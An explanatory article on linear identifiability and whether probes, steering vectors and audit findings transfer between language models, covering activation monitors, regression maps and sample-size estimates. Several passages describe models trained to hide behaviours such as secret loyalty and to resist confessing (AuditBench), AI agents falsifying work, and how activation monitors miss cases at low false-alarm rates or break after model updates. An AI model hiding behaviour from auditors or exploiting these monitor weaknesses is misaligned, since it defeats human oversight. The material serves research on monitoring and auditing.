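# What Linear Identifiability Guarantees When Probes, Steering Vectors and Audits Are Moved Between Models

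## Probes, steering vectors and the question of moving them between models

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, called internal representations, which developers can use to detect that a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack, push the model's writing toward a topic, or search the model for behaviour that nobody intended. Almost all of this work is specific to the model it was done on, and developers replace their models often. Linear identifiability is a mathematical result that bears on whether the work can be moved to a new model. Under certain conditions, two models with the same output probabilities have internal representations that differ only by an invertible linear map. How much this helps in practice depends on what one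 wants to move and how nearly the conditions hold.

### Hidden states and output probabilities

Most current language models are transformers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a running sum. A table turns each token into a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back. The sum at a given token after a given layer is the hidden state, written h, which many papers call an activation or a representation. Its width, the number of coordinates, ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a width of 1,600.

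After the last layer the model scores its whole vocabulary against the hidden state. It stores one vector u(y) for each token y, the token's unembedding, and takes the dot product of h and u(y): multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the products. The result is the token's score, or logit. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

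p(y | x) = exp(h(x) · u(y)) / Σ exp(h(x) · u(y′))

Here x is the text so far, and the sum runs over all tokens y′. Suppose a toy model with two coordinates and three tokens has the hidden state (2, 1) and the unembeddings (1, 0) for "yes", (0, 1) for "no" and (−1, 1) for "perhaps". The logits are then 2, 1 and −1, and the probabilities are about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Adding the same number to all three logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, because it cancels in the division, so the outputs depend only on differences between logits. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved their theorem for a family of models with this softmax form, which they say includes GPT-2 and GPT-3.

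### Probes

A probe is a weight vector w of the same width as the hidden state h. The dot product of w and h gives a score for some property of the text, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. In the toy model, if w is (1, −1) and the threshold is 0, the probe flags a text with hidden state (2, 1), which scores 1, and passes a text with hidden state (1, 2), which scores −1.

To find w, a researcher collects texts with and without the property, runs the model on them, records the hidden states at one layer and fits the weights that best separate the two groups. The simplest choice of direction is the mean difference, which is the average hidden state for texts with the property minus the average for texts without it.

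Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes of this general kind at Google DeepMind to catch prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. Their linear version averages w · h over all the tokens of a prompt, and when the score passes the threshold, the system can step in before the model continues its answer. Probes are attractive because they add only a little arithmetic to hidden states the model has already computed, whereas a second language model that checks every exchange could double the price of running the first. Using probe designs more elaborate than the linear one, Kramár and colleagues matched the accuracy of language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and their results informed probes that now run in user-facing versions of Gemini. A probe that flags safety-relevant inputs or behaviour on a deployed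 model is called an activation monitor. They also found that probes fitted to short prompts did badly on long ones, and one would expect a probe to keep this weakness when moved to any other model.

The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports values of 0.96 to 0.98 for its best probes of truthfulness and sentiment. Because AUROC does not depend on a threshold, it can overstate how well a monitor works at the low false-alarm rates needed to screen millions of ordinary conversations. In the benchmark *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold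 set so that 2% of neutral turns raised a false alarm, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 18.9%.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is added to a model's hidden state while the model runs and changes what the later layers compute. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made one from two single-word prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second hidden state from the first at a chosen layer, scaled the difference, and added it while the model processed a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unaltered model continued with an insult. With the vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". In GPT-2-XL, adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding words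 from about 2% to more than 90%. Later work usually averages over many examples, so the steering vector is a mean difference.

Strong enough steering changes everything the model writes, so a fair comparison of steering vectors has to hold that damage fixed. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution departs from another. It averages the logarithm of the ratio of each token's two probabilities, weighted by the first distribution's probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and identical distributions give 0. If a model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and steering shifts the split to 53:47, the divergence is about 0.002 nats. A shift to 60:40 gives about 0.02, and one to 90:10 about 0.5. Sadeghi and Becker compared their steering vectors at between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats on neutral sentences,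 which is a small change. KL divergence also measures how closely the outputs of two separate models agree.

### Audits

An audit checks whether a model has a given property. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) study alignment auditing, the search for hidden or unintended behaviours in AI systems. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 such behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or undue deference to users, and trained them further to resist confessing it. An investigator agent, itself a language model, examined each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

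Some of the agent's tools work on the target's internals. One adds steering vectors, and another applies the unembeddings to a hidden state from an intermediate layer to see which tokens already score highest. These tools helped only in some cases. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had undergone the milder training against confession. Over the whole set, steering toward honesty lowered the success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, and the best tool, at 58.0%, used only prompts and completions. Even when internals supply evidence, somebody has to weigh scores, steered answers and ordinary transcripts and judge what the audit should claim about the model.

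### Why a vector from one model means nothing in another

The most obvious obstacle to moving a probe between models is that their hidden states can differ in width. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) lists hidden states of 2,048 coordinates for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and 4,096 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The dot product of a probe from one and a hidden state from the other is undefined because the two vectors have different lengths.

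A probe can fail to transfer even between models of equal width, because there is no reason to expect separate training runs to settle on the same axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the space of hidden states, together with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. Suppose a second toy model is the first one turned by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a) for hidden states and unembeddings alike. All its logits and probabilities are the same. The two texts from the probe example now have hidden states (−1, 2) and (−2, 1), and the old probe (1, −1) gives both of them −3, so it can no longer tell them apart. The property is still just as easy to find, since the turned probe (1, 1) gives 1 and −1 again.

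Hidden states also differ in size between models. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker chose, a hidden state has a norm of about 10 in a Llama model, 40 in a Qwen model and 40,000 in Google's Gemma. A steering vector that would severely disrupt a hidden state in the Llama model would barely change one in Gemma.

Whether two models "represent truth in the same way" depends on which differences we ignore. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models encode concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that it is really a family of hypotheses, which differ in what representations they treat as the same. Linear identifiability uses a permissive standard, under which two representations are the same if some invertible linear map, such as a rotation, stretch or shear, turns one into the other.

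### The hope

If the spaces of models A and B differ only by a map of this kind, then anyone who knows the map can translate. In practice researchers fit an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

They run both models on the same texts to get paired hidden states, then estimate M and b by regression. The texts don't need labels such as true or false, harmful or harmless. R² measures the fit as the share of the variation in B's hidden states that the map explains. It is 1 for a perfect map and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the average. Sadeghi and Becker's maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma reached an R² of 0.48 to 0.70 on neutral text but only 0.13 to 0.47 on the texts about truth and sentiment, so a map between real models can leave most of the variation unexplained on the relevant texts.

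Moving a probe to a new model would save considerable work. Bakker and Louizos list what the owner otherwise has to do: obtain labelled hidden states, choose a layer, and fit and validate a new probe. Roeder and colleagues already wanted representations similar enough for "interchangeable use in downstream tasks", and saw identifiability as a way to avoid wasteful retraining. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) went further. They proposed that an affine map approximately links the hidden states of models with the same tokenizer (the rule that cuts text into tokens) and the same training data, whatever their sizes. Small models could then serve as a sandbox for large ones. The evidence for this proposal has to come from experiments, because the theorem concerns the final hidden states of models with equal outputs, while Bello and colleagues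 want to match layers inside models that clearly differ in how well they predict text.

Bakker and Louizos move probes between models without fitting a map. They describe each text by the angles between its hidden state and those of a few hundred fixed "anchor" texts, so every model yields the same number of coordinates in the same order. On average, a probe moved this way kept at least 85% of its above-chance AUROC, but results varied widely. For probes that pick out the correct answer to a two-option question, moving to another model barely lowered AUROC on MMLU, a set of exam questions (0.959 against 0.962), but lowered it much more on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions (0.725 against 0.891). Rotation and uniform scaling preserve angles but a general linear map does not, so the method requires the two models to be more alike than linear identifiability guarantees.

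### A score, an intervention and a verdict

The aim in moving a probe from model A to model B is to find a weight vector for B that gives each text about the same score as the probe gave it in A. A steering vector changes a model's activations, so its counterpart in B should affect B's later layers as the original affected A's.

Probes and steering vectors also need different arithmetic when moved between models. Let B be the first toy model with its first coordinate doubled, so that the two texts sit at (4, 1) and (2, 2). The steering vector (1, 0) must become (2, 0) to have the same effect, because distances along that axis have doubled. The probe (1, −1) must become (0.5, −1) to give the old scores of 1 and −1. If the probe's first weight were doubled instead, the scores would be 7 and 2. The ranking and AUROC would not change, but both scores would exceed the threshold of 0, so the monitor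 would flag both texts.

In general, if M is the matrix that maps A's hidden states to B's, the steering law multiplies a steering vector by M. The probe law multiplies a probe by the transpose of the reverse map, which takes B's hidden states back to A's. When M is exact and invertible, the reverse map is M⁻¹, and the moved probe gives every text its old score because w · (M⁻¹h_B) = ((M⁻¹)ᵀw) · h_B.

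An audit yields a verdict, for example, that model A has no secret loyalty to any government. Unlike a probe or steering vector, a verdict can't be moved to model B by multiplying it by a matrix. It is a claim about A's behaviour on all the inputs it might meet, and auditors tested only a few of them. Auditors can move the probes and steering vectors that produced the evidence and run them again on B, but whether B deserves the same verdict also depends on inputs where nobody has compared the two models.

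### The order of the cases

The theorem holds exactly only when two models have identical outputs. The first case lets the outputs differ slightly, which is enough to break the guarantee. The next covers how to estimate the map from paired texts. The rest are measurements between real models, starting with truthfulness and sentiment directions among Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Transfer from small models to large ones comes next. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used linear maps to do this for both probes and steering vectors. The last cases are attempts to move backdoor removal and refusal steering.

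But developers often modify a model instead of replacing it, by quantising it (storing the weights at lower precision) or fine-tuning it (training it further), and leave the old monitor in place. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) treats such monitors as tied to the geometry of one checkpoint (a saved version of the weights). In the last case, somebody applies an audit result to a model that gives the same outputs as the audited one on every tested input but different outputs on others.

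## Two models with nearly identical outputs: why the guarantee no longer holds

The exact theorem covers two models that give every token the same probability after every text. It also requires the diversity condition, which holds when a model's hidden states span the whole representation space and the differences between its unembeddings do too. Separately trained language models never give exactly equal probabilities. When the gap between their outputs is measured by KL divergence, the usual measure, a small gap doesn't guarantee that a linear map approximately relates their hidden states. Some other measures do give that guarantee.

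### Matching outputs, unrelated hidden states

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) by constructing pairs of models. An example with four tokens and two coordinates is enough to follow the steps.

In the first model, the unembeddings of tokens A, B, C and D point east, north, west and south, and all have length ρ. Every hidden state has length 1 and points roughly along the unembedding of its most probable next token, so the texts form four clusters. The second model is a copy, except that C's unembedding points south and D's points west. The A and B clusters stay in place, and the C and D clusters turn with their unembeddings, so every text keeps the same angle to the unembedding of its most probable next token.

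No linear map takes the first model's hidden states to the second's. The A and B clusters span the plane and are in the same place in both models, so the only linear map that fits them is the identity, which wrongly leaves C in the west. A linear regression would still return a map, but when fitted to the centres of the four clusters, it has an R² of 0.5 and sends A and B to the same point.

So far the outputs differ as well. For example, a text's hidden state might lie 20 degrees from C's direction, on the side nearer B. With ρ = 1, the first model gives C a probability of 0.505 and B, the next most likely, 0.278. In the second model, the quarter turn puts the text on the side nearer D. C still gets 0.505, but D gets 0.278 and B only 0.077. The KL divergence between the two models' outputs for this text is 0.21 nats.

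The last step is to lengthen the unembeddings while leaving the hidden states unchanged. Every logit is proportional to ρ, so C's lead over the other tokens grows with ρ, and the softmax turns a large lead into a probability close to 1. At ρ = 10 both models give C a probability of 99.7%, and the KL divergence is 0.032. At ρ = 20 the divergence is below 0.0002.

A linear probe that works on the first model can do no better than chance on the second. Suppose a monitor on the first model flags texts whose likely next token is B or C. Those clusters are neighbours, in the north and west, and the probe (−1, 1) separates them from A and D. In the second model, B and C lie on opposite sides of the origin, and so do A and D. If the clusters have the same size and shape, every linear probe on the second model has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, even one trained on that model's own labelled texts.

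Nielsen and colleagues ran the construction with unembeddings spaced evenly around a circle and then permuted. As they raised ρ from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001. They compared the hidden states using the mean canonical correlation, which pairs directions in the two spaces so that scores along them correlate as strongly as possible, then averages the correlations. It is 1 when an invertible linear map connects the spaces, but here it never rose above 0.001.

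The theorem shows that for any positive KL divergence, however small, two models can be that close while no linear map connects their hidden states, provided the vocabulary has more tokens than the hidden state has coordinates. Both models can satisfy the diversity condition. No continuous function connects the two sets of hidden states either, because two texts on either side of a border between clusters can have hidden states that are arbitrarily close together in the first model and at right angles in the second. A corollary shows that if each input has one correct label, both models can reach a training loss arbitrarily close to zero and still differ in this way.

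The construction's main weakness as a guide to language models is that it relies on nearly certain predictions. Nielsen and colleagues reply that often only a few next tokens are plausible. That is true, but ordinary text also has many positions where a model spreads its probability widely, and there the tokens below the top one also matter. The theorem removes the guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often real models behave like the constructed ones.

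### Image classifiers with equal losses

Nielsen and colleagues trained ten classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifiers differed only in their random seed. Each was a ResNet18, a standard image network, with its final representation cut to two dimensions so that it could be plotted.

Each class formed a cluster. Trucks were next to automobiles and cats next to dogs in all ten runs, but the positions of other classes varied between runs. In one model the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. These two models had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55.

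This looks like the permutation in the theorem and shows that equal losses can go with different geometry, but the two models' outputs are not close. The KL divergence between them was 1.13 in one direction and 1.12 in the other, higher than for any of the constructed pairs above. A loss of 1.19 is also poor, since giving all ten classes equal probability would score 2.30. Two dimensions force the ten classes into a ring, where each has room for only two neighbours. Spaces with several thousand dimensions don't have this limit, so the result may not carry over to language models.

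### A distance that does bound the mismatch

KL divergence stays small despite the swap because it weights each token's log-probability difference by that token's probability. In the four-token example at ρ = 20, the two models' log-probabilities for B differ by 25.6 nats, but the first model gives B a probability of about six in a million, so this difference adds almost nothing to the average.

The hidden state, however, depends on improbable tokens as much as on probable ones. For any token y and a fixed reference token y₀,

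log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = h(x) · (u(y) − u(y₀))

Each such log-ratio is one linear equation in h(x), and enough of them determine h(x). If the log-ratios differ between two models, their hidden states may not be linearly related, even if both models would rarely produce the tokens involved.

Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined a log-likelihood variance distance, which gives every token equal weight. Write ψ(y) for the standard deviation, over texts, of the log-ratio above, and use a prime for the second model. For each token, compute

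sd over x of [ log p(y | x) / ψ(y) − log p′(y | x) / ψ′(y) ]

and do the same with y₀ in place of y in the two log-probabilities. The distance is the largest value over the tokens, or the largest value of a matching quantity in which texts and tokens exchange roles, whichever is greater. (Two further terms, with a weight of 0.00001 in the experiments, make it a proper metric.) On the constructed pair it stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost ten-thousandfold.

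This distance does limit how much the two models' representations can differ. If it is at most ε, their dissimilarity is at most 2Mε, where M is the width of the hidden state and a dissimilarity of 0 is a perfect match up to certain linear maps. Dissimilarity can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M). That threshold is 0.25 for the two-dimensional models, and the pair of CIFAR-10 classifiers had a distance of 1.55. For a language model with a width of 4,096, the threshold is about 0.00012. Since ψ sets the unit, the log-probabilities of the worst-matched token would have to agree to within about 1/8,000 of their usual variation between texts, and two separately trained models will not come near that.

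The actual dissimilarity is probably lower than the bound. When Nielsen and colleagues added growing amounts of noise to one two-dimensional model, the distance reached 0.25 while the dissimilarity stayed below 0.1, and they say that the bound is not tight. The bound also applies only to final hidden states of equal width, and takes its maximum over all tokens but one.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) gives a bound based on KL divergence that holds if no token's probability falls below a floor τ. The bound is proportional to √KL · |log τ| / √τ. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, τ can't be higher than 1 in 100,000, so |log τ| / √τ is at least about 3,600. It is much larger in practice, because real models give many tokens far lower probabilities. Unless the bound's other factors are small, the KL divergence between two language models would have to be extremely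 low for the bound to be useful.

Nielsen and colleagues found some encouraging evidence that the mismatch shrinks as networks get wider. They trained small classifiers on synthetic points in a plane, with hidden layers 16 to 256 units wide and twenty seeds per width, and kept the models that passed 90% accuracy. The wider networks were closer to one another in the log-likelihood variance distance, and their representations were more alike and varied less between seeds. This agrees with an earlier remark by Roeder and colleagues that learned representations approach linear equivalence as models and datasets grow. But the final representation always had two dimensions, and the bound loosens as the dimension M grows, so the experiment doesn't show whether models with thousands of dimensions would be close enough for the bound to apply.

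Equal benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that a probe will transfer between two models. A low KL divergence is better evidence, but it mostly reflects the tokens that were likely on the texts used to measure it. On ordinary prose, the words a model would need to help with a cyberattack have tiny probabilities, so two models could give those words quite different relative probabilities and still have a low KL divergence. The probe may still transfer, but the outputs alone aren't enough to show that it will.

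### Reading one language model through another's output head

The closest test on language models measures how much of a linear relation remains between two models whose outputs plainly differ. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted affine maps from the final hidden states of a source model to those of a target model, using 4,000 examples per map and changing neither model. They then ran the source on a prompt, mapped its final hidden state at each step, and used the target's unembeddings to pick the next token. The models ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

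On 100 MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 70% correctly by itself and 68% through the output head of Llama-3-8B. Llama fell from 58% by itself to 48% through Qwen's head, although a second run in the same paper, made to compare layers, gave 58%. With 100 questions the standard error is about five points, so small differences mean little. Qwen also scored 68% through the head of Gemma-3-270M, which scored 22% by itself, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The knowledge evidently came from the source model, as Gorbett and Jana conclude. But the target's head only had to tell four letters apart, which is an easy test of a map between models.

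Writing whole answers was harder for the stitched pairs. Gorbett and Jana gave them 100 prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and had two language models grade the answers from 1 to 10. They measured tokenizer agreement as the share of positions in a text where both models' tokenizers produced the same token.

| Source → target | Token agreement | Judges' score |
|---|---|---|
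| Qwen2.5-7B → Llama-3-8B | 0.925 | 4.47 |
| Llama-3-8B → Qwen2.5-7B | 0.925 | 3.90 |
| Mistral-Nemo → Qwen2.5-14B | 0.672 | 4.13 |
| Qwen2.5-14B → Mistral-Nemo | 0.672 | 1.86 |
| Qwen3-4B → Gemma-3-12B | 0.227 | 1.68 |
| Llama-3.2-1B → Llama-3-8B | 1.000 | 1.83 |
| Llama-3-8B alone | – | 7.05 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B alone | – | 4.00 |

The best pairs wrote coherent text, but only about as well as a single half-billion-parameter model. One answer about dogs' sense of smell kept repeating "highly specialized". On a scale of 1 to 5, human raters gave the good pairs 3.0 and large unaltered models 4.5.

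Among 23 pairs of larger models, token agreement correlated with quality at 0.898. This makes sense because a final hidden state encodes a prediction of the next token, and models that split text differently are predicting different things. But agreement alone isn't enough. Mistral-Nemo and Qwen2.5-14B work in one direction and fail in the other, although the pair of tokenizers is the same both ways, and Llama-3.2-1B fails even though its tokenizer is identical to its target's. Gorbett and Jana attribute the small models' failures to a lack of capacity in the source model.

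They also tried mapping earlier layers between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. At a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network, MMLU accuracy was zero, and they infer that linear compatibility exists only in the last layer or two. That inference seems too strong. As they describe the test, the mapped state goes directly to the target's output head, where even the target's own states from a quarter of the way through would decode badly, because the remaining layers have not yet acted on them. They report that every fit reached machine precision, but a linear map with about 4,000 weights per output can't exactly fit 1.55 million pairs of real hidden states, so the figure presumably describes the numerical solver. It is therefore unknown how well the maps predicted the intermediate states.

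Their experiments on text classification are closer to moving a probe. They trained a linear classifier on one model's embeddings (vectors that summarise a whole text), then gave it mapped embeddings from another model. With maps fitted on the task's own texts, accuracy fell only slightly on easy tasks, such as from 94.5% to 93.1% on film-review sentiment when Gemini's classifier received OpenAI's embeddings. Accuracy fell more when moving from Gemini to Cohere, from 97.0% to 91.2% on sorting questions by type and from 65.0% to 56.8% on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

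Confidence transferred less reliably than accuracy. Gorbett and Jana used the classifier's confidence to pick out texts from an unrelated dataset, and the AUROC dropped from 0.921 to 0.766 for Gemini to Cohere on the question-sorting task. It rose for some other pairs. These numbers are rough, since the paper gives two baselines, 0.738 and 0.954, for OpenAI's classifier on the same comparison, but a monitor with a fixed threshold depends on confidence scores.

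Finally, they fitted the maps on Wikipedia articles and film reviews unrelated to the task. On DBpedia, which has 14 topics, accuracy was between 53.5% and 79.6%, against 99% for the target's own classifier. They take this as evidence that the relation between two models is largely independent of the task, but a loss of 20 to 45 points is hard to reconcile with that. Adding 128 texts from the task to the fitting data raised accuracy to between 94.1% and 96.5%. On question sorting, the same addition gave 81.0% to 87.4%. That is only a few points better than training a new classifier on those 128 examples without a map, which gave 77.6% to 82.8%.

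## Estimating the map from paired texts: how many are needed and what they leave undetermined

A fitted map depends on how many texts are run through both models and on what those texts are about. Gorbett and Jana found the effect of subject matter when they fitted maps on texts unrelated to the task. Ordinary regression theory accounts for both effects and gives a rough estimate of how many texts a map needs.

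Fitting the map requires first deciding which hidden states to pair. If the two models share a tokenizer, the states at the same token form a pair. Otherwise the choice is less obvious. Gorbett and Jana matched each token of one model to the first token of the other that ends at the same character or later. If one tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness" and the other splits it into "unhapp" and "iness", then "un" is matched to "unhapp", whose hidden state reflects four letters that the first model has not yet processed. Sadeghi and Becker used only the state at the last token of each text. Both models have processed the same words by then, but each text yields only one pair.

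### Three estimators

Let X be the matrix whose columns are model A's hidden states on m texts, after subtracting their average, and let Y be the same for model B. Least squares picks the M and b that minimise the total squared distance between B's hidden states and M h_A + b. The solution is

M = Y Xᵀ (X Xᵀ)⁻¹, b = (average of h_B) − M (average of h_A)

The method places no restrictions on M, so it suits any linear relation. It works well if B's hidden state is a linear function of A's plus an error unrelated to A's. X Xᵀ must also be invertible, which requires more texts than A's hidden state has coordinates.

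Ridge regression adds a penalty, α times the sum of M's squared weights. The formula becomes

M = Y Xᵀ (X Xᵀ + αI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse now always exists. In exchange, the penalty pulls every weight toward zero, which is sensible if one expects M's weights to be about equally small in all directions. Sadeghi and Becker chose α by testing several values on held-out neutral texts. Gorbett and Jana fixed it at 0.0001, which is almost certainly negligible over 1.55 million pairs.

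Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections. It takes the singular value decomposition Y Xᵀ = U S Vᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal, and returns Q = U Vᵀ. This assumes more than linear identifiability guarantees, since the theorem also permits stretches and shears. *When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) shows when the assumption is reasonable. If the dot products between texts in the two models differ by a root-mean-square amount δ, then after the best rotation the average squared distance between paired vectors is at most √(2D) · δ, where D is the width. The bound is tight in the worst case but loose for wide models. For vectors of length 1 and a width of 4,096, √(2D) is about 90. The average squared distance can't exceed 2, so the bound is informative only if δ is below 0.022. In the paper's tests on seven text-embedding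 models, the measured distances were well below the bound.

Their experiments support the rotation more strongly than the theory does. In one test, they embedded search queries with one model and documents with another, then aligned the two. Rotations consistently beat unconstrained linear maps when the query model was the stronger one, but unconstrained maps could win when it was the weaker. In a second test, which is closer to moving a probe, they trained classifiers for 19 film genres on one version of a recommender system's embeddings and ran them on later versions after alignment. The rotation again gave a higher average AUROC than the linear map. But a rotation is to be expected here, because successive versions of one recommender are much more alike than two language models from different companies, and the loss that trained these embeddings doesn't change under rotation.

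### How many pairs fix the map

If B's hidden states are an exact linear function of A's and A has d coordinates, d texts are enough to determine the map, provided no text's hidden state in A is a linear combination of the others. In the toy model from earlier, the two texts have hidden states (2, 1) and (1, 2), which become (4, 1) and (2, 2) in the copy with the first coordinate doubled. The only matrix that maps the first pair of points to the second pair doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second coordinate unchanged.

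If the offset b is also unknown, estimating the map takes d + 1 texts instead of d. With only two texts, the map that sends (a, c) to (2a, −a) + (0, 3) also fits both points exactly, even though it discards the second coordinate. A third text, off the line through the first two, would rule out this map.

With too few texts, or texts that are too similar, A's hidden states span only r of the d directions. The data then determine M on those r directions and leave it undetermined on the others, because adding any matrix that sends the r directions to zero doesn't change the fit. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, notes that if every sampled input lies in a hyperplane, the component of the coefficient vector orthogonal to it cannot be estimated, and that this component matters when a new input falls outside the hyperplane.

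*Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026), a note that mainly criticises another paper's proof, gives the corresponding result for rotations. If the pairs span r of k directions, any rotation or reflection of the remaining k − r directions fits equally well, which leaves (k − r)(k − r − 1)/2 parameters undetermined. At r = k − 1, this number is zero and only a possible reflection remains undetermined. Determining a rotation up to that reflection therefore takes only one pair fewer than determining a general map.

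Researchers fit maps with far fewer texts than coordinates. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) reports least-squares maps between five models, each fitted on 128 inputs. The largest map had 2,048 × 2,048 weights, about 4.2 million, and 128 inputs leave at least 94% of them undetermined. Each test mapped a held-out input from one model to another and picked the nearest of 32 candidates there. The nearest candidate was the same input 70% to 97% of the time, against 3% by chance.

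That result is real, but it doesn't show that the maps are good for probes, because telling 32 inputs apart only requires a map to be accurate in the few directions where ordinary inputs differ most. When the data don't fully determine M, standard solvers return the solution with the smallest weights, which sends every unseen direction to zero. A steering vector therefore loses any part outside the span of A's 128 hidden states, and a probe moved with the transposed reverse map has no weight outside the span of B's.

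### What noise adds

No real pair of models is related by an exact linear map. Noise here means the part of B's hidden state that can't be predicted linearly from A's. The regression formulas treat this part as random, although hidden states aren't random in the usual sense.

Li gives the rate for rotations. Let the hidden states have k uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, let the noise in each coordinate have standard deviation σ, and let there be m pairs, with m at least a fixed multiple of k. Then the error of the estimated rotation in its worst direction is of order σ√(k/m). To bring the error down to τ, it is enough to have

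m ≈ kσ²/τ²

pairs, up to a constant. For k = 4,000, σ = 0.3 and τ = 0.1 this gives 4,000 × 0.09 / 0.01 = 36,000 pairs. The proof passes through unconstrained least squares, so the same rate holds there.

The constant is not negligible. Mourtada's formulas let us calculate it for least squares in an ideal case. When the relation is linear, least squares has the smallest worst-case prediction error of any estimator. With Gaussian inputs, n pairs, width d and noise variance σ², estimating the map adds σ²d/(n − d − 1) to the squared error in each output coordinate. Other input distributions hardly help, because the worst-case added error is always at least σ²d/(n − d + 1).

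The table applies the Gaussian formula to two models of width 4,000 that differ by a rotation plus noise with σ = 0.3. The last column is the typical error in a mapped steering vector of length 1.

| Paired texts | R² on new texts | Error in a mapped unit vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4,400 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 5,000 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 8,000 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 12,800 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| 36,000 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
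| 144,000 | 0.92 | 0.05 |

With barely more texts than coordinates, least squares fits its training texts almost perfectly, but the resulting map is nearly useless. As texts are added, R² on new texts climbs quickly and levels off near its ceiling of 0.92, while the error in a mapped vector is still falling. With 36,000 pairs, that error is about 0.1 for a typical direction. The worst direction has about twice the typical error and takes about 144,000 pairs to reach 0.1.

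These counts roughly halve if the map is assumed to be a rotation, because a rotation has d(d − 1)/2 free numbers and a general matrix has d². *Optimal Orthogonal Group Synchronization and Rotation Group Synchronization* (2021) gives the exact optimum for a related problem, recovering n unknown orthogonal matrices from noisy measurements of their relative rotations. If each measurement is available with probability p, the best achievable squared error is σ²d(d − 1)/(2np). Averaging the same measurements without the orthogonality constraint would give about σ²d²/(np).

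Real models are noisier than the example. If the map explains only half of the variation in B's hidden states, σ is 1 instead of 0.3, and the formula gives 400,000 pairs instead of 36,000. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 texts, about three for each coordinate of Llama's hidden state, so too few texts may account for part of the variation those maps missed. Gorbett and Jana got 1.55 million pairs from 4,000 examples by using every token, but neighbouring tokens have similar hidden states, so these pairs constrain the map far less than 1.55 million independent ones would. Maystre and colleagues found that retrieval stopped improving after roughly 10,000 documents, but they were fitting rotations between text-embedding models and judging them by search results.

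If the relation between the two models' representations isn't linear, no number of paired texts will make a linear map fit it exactly. Least squares will converge on the best linear map for the kind of text it was given, and another kind of text can have a different best map. A million Wikipedia sentences would give a very precise estimate of the best map for Wikipedia sentences, but that map could still fit other text poorly.

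### Moving one probe without fitting the whole map

The probe law multiplies A's probe w by the transpose of the reverse map, the one that predicts A's hidden states from B's. With ridge regression the reverse map is X Yᵀ (Y Yᵀ + αI)⁻¹, so the moved probe is

w_B = (Y Yᵀ + αI)⁻¹ Y (Xᵀ w)

The last factor, Xᵀ w, is the list of scores that A's probe gives to the m texts, after subtracting their average. The rest is the formula for ridge regression of those scores on B's hidden states. Moving a probe by the probe law therefore gives exactly the same probe as running A's probe on unlabelled texts and fitting a ridge regression on B's hidden states to reproduce the scores. This can be done without computing the full map, which for two models of width 4,096 would have 16.8 million weights, compared with 4,096 for the moved probe.

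The score regression saves arithmetic and storage, but it needs about as many texts, because each coordinate of A already had its own regression on B's hidden states and the score regression is one more of the same kind. In the table's example, a moved probe of length 1 has the same typical error as a mapped steering vector. The identity also fails for Procrustes, because the rotation constraint ties all the coordinates together.

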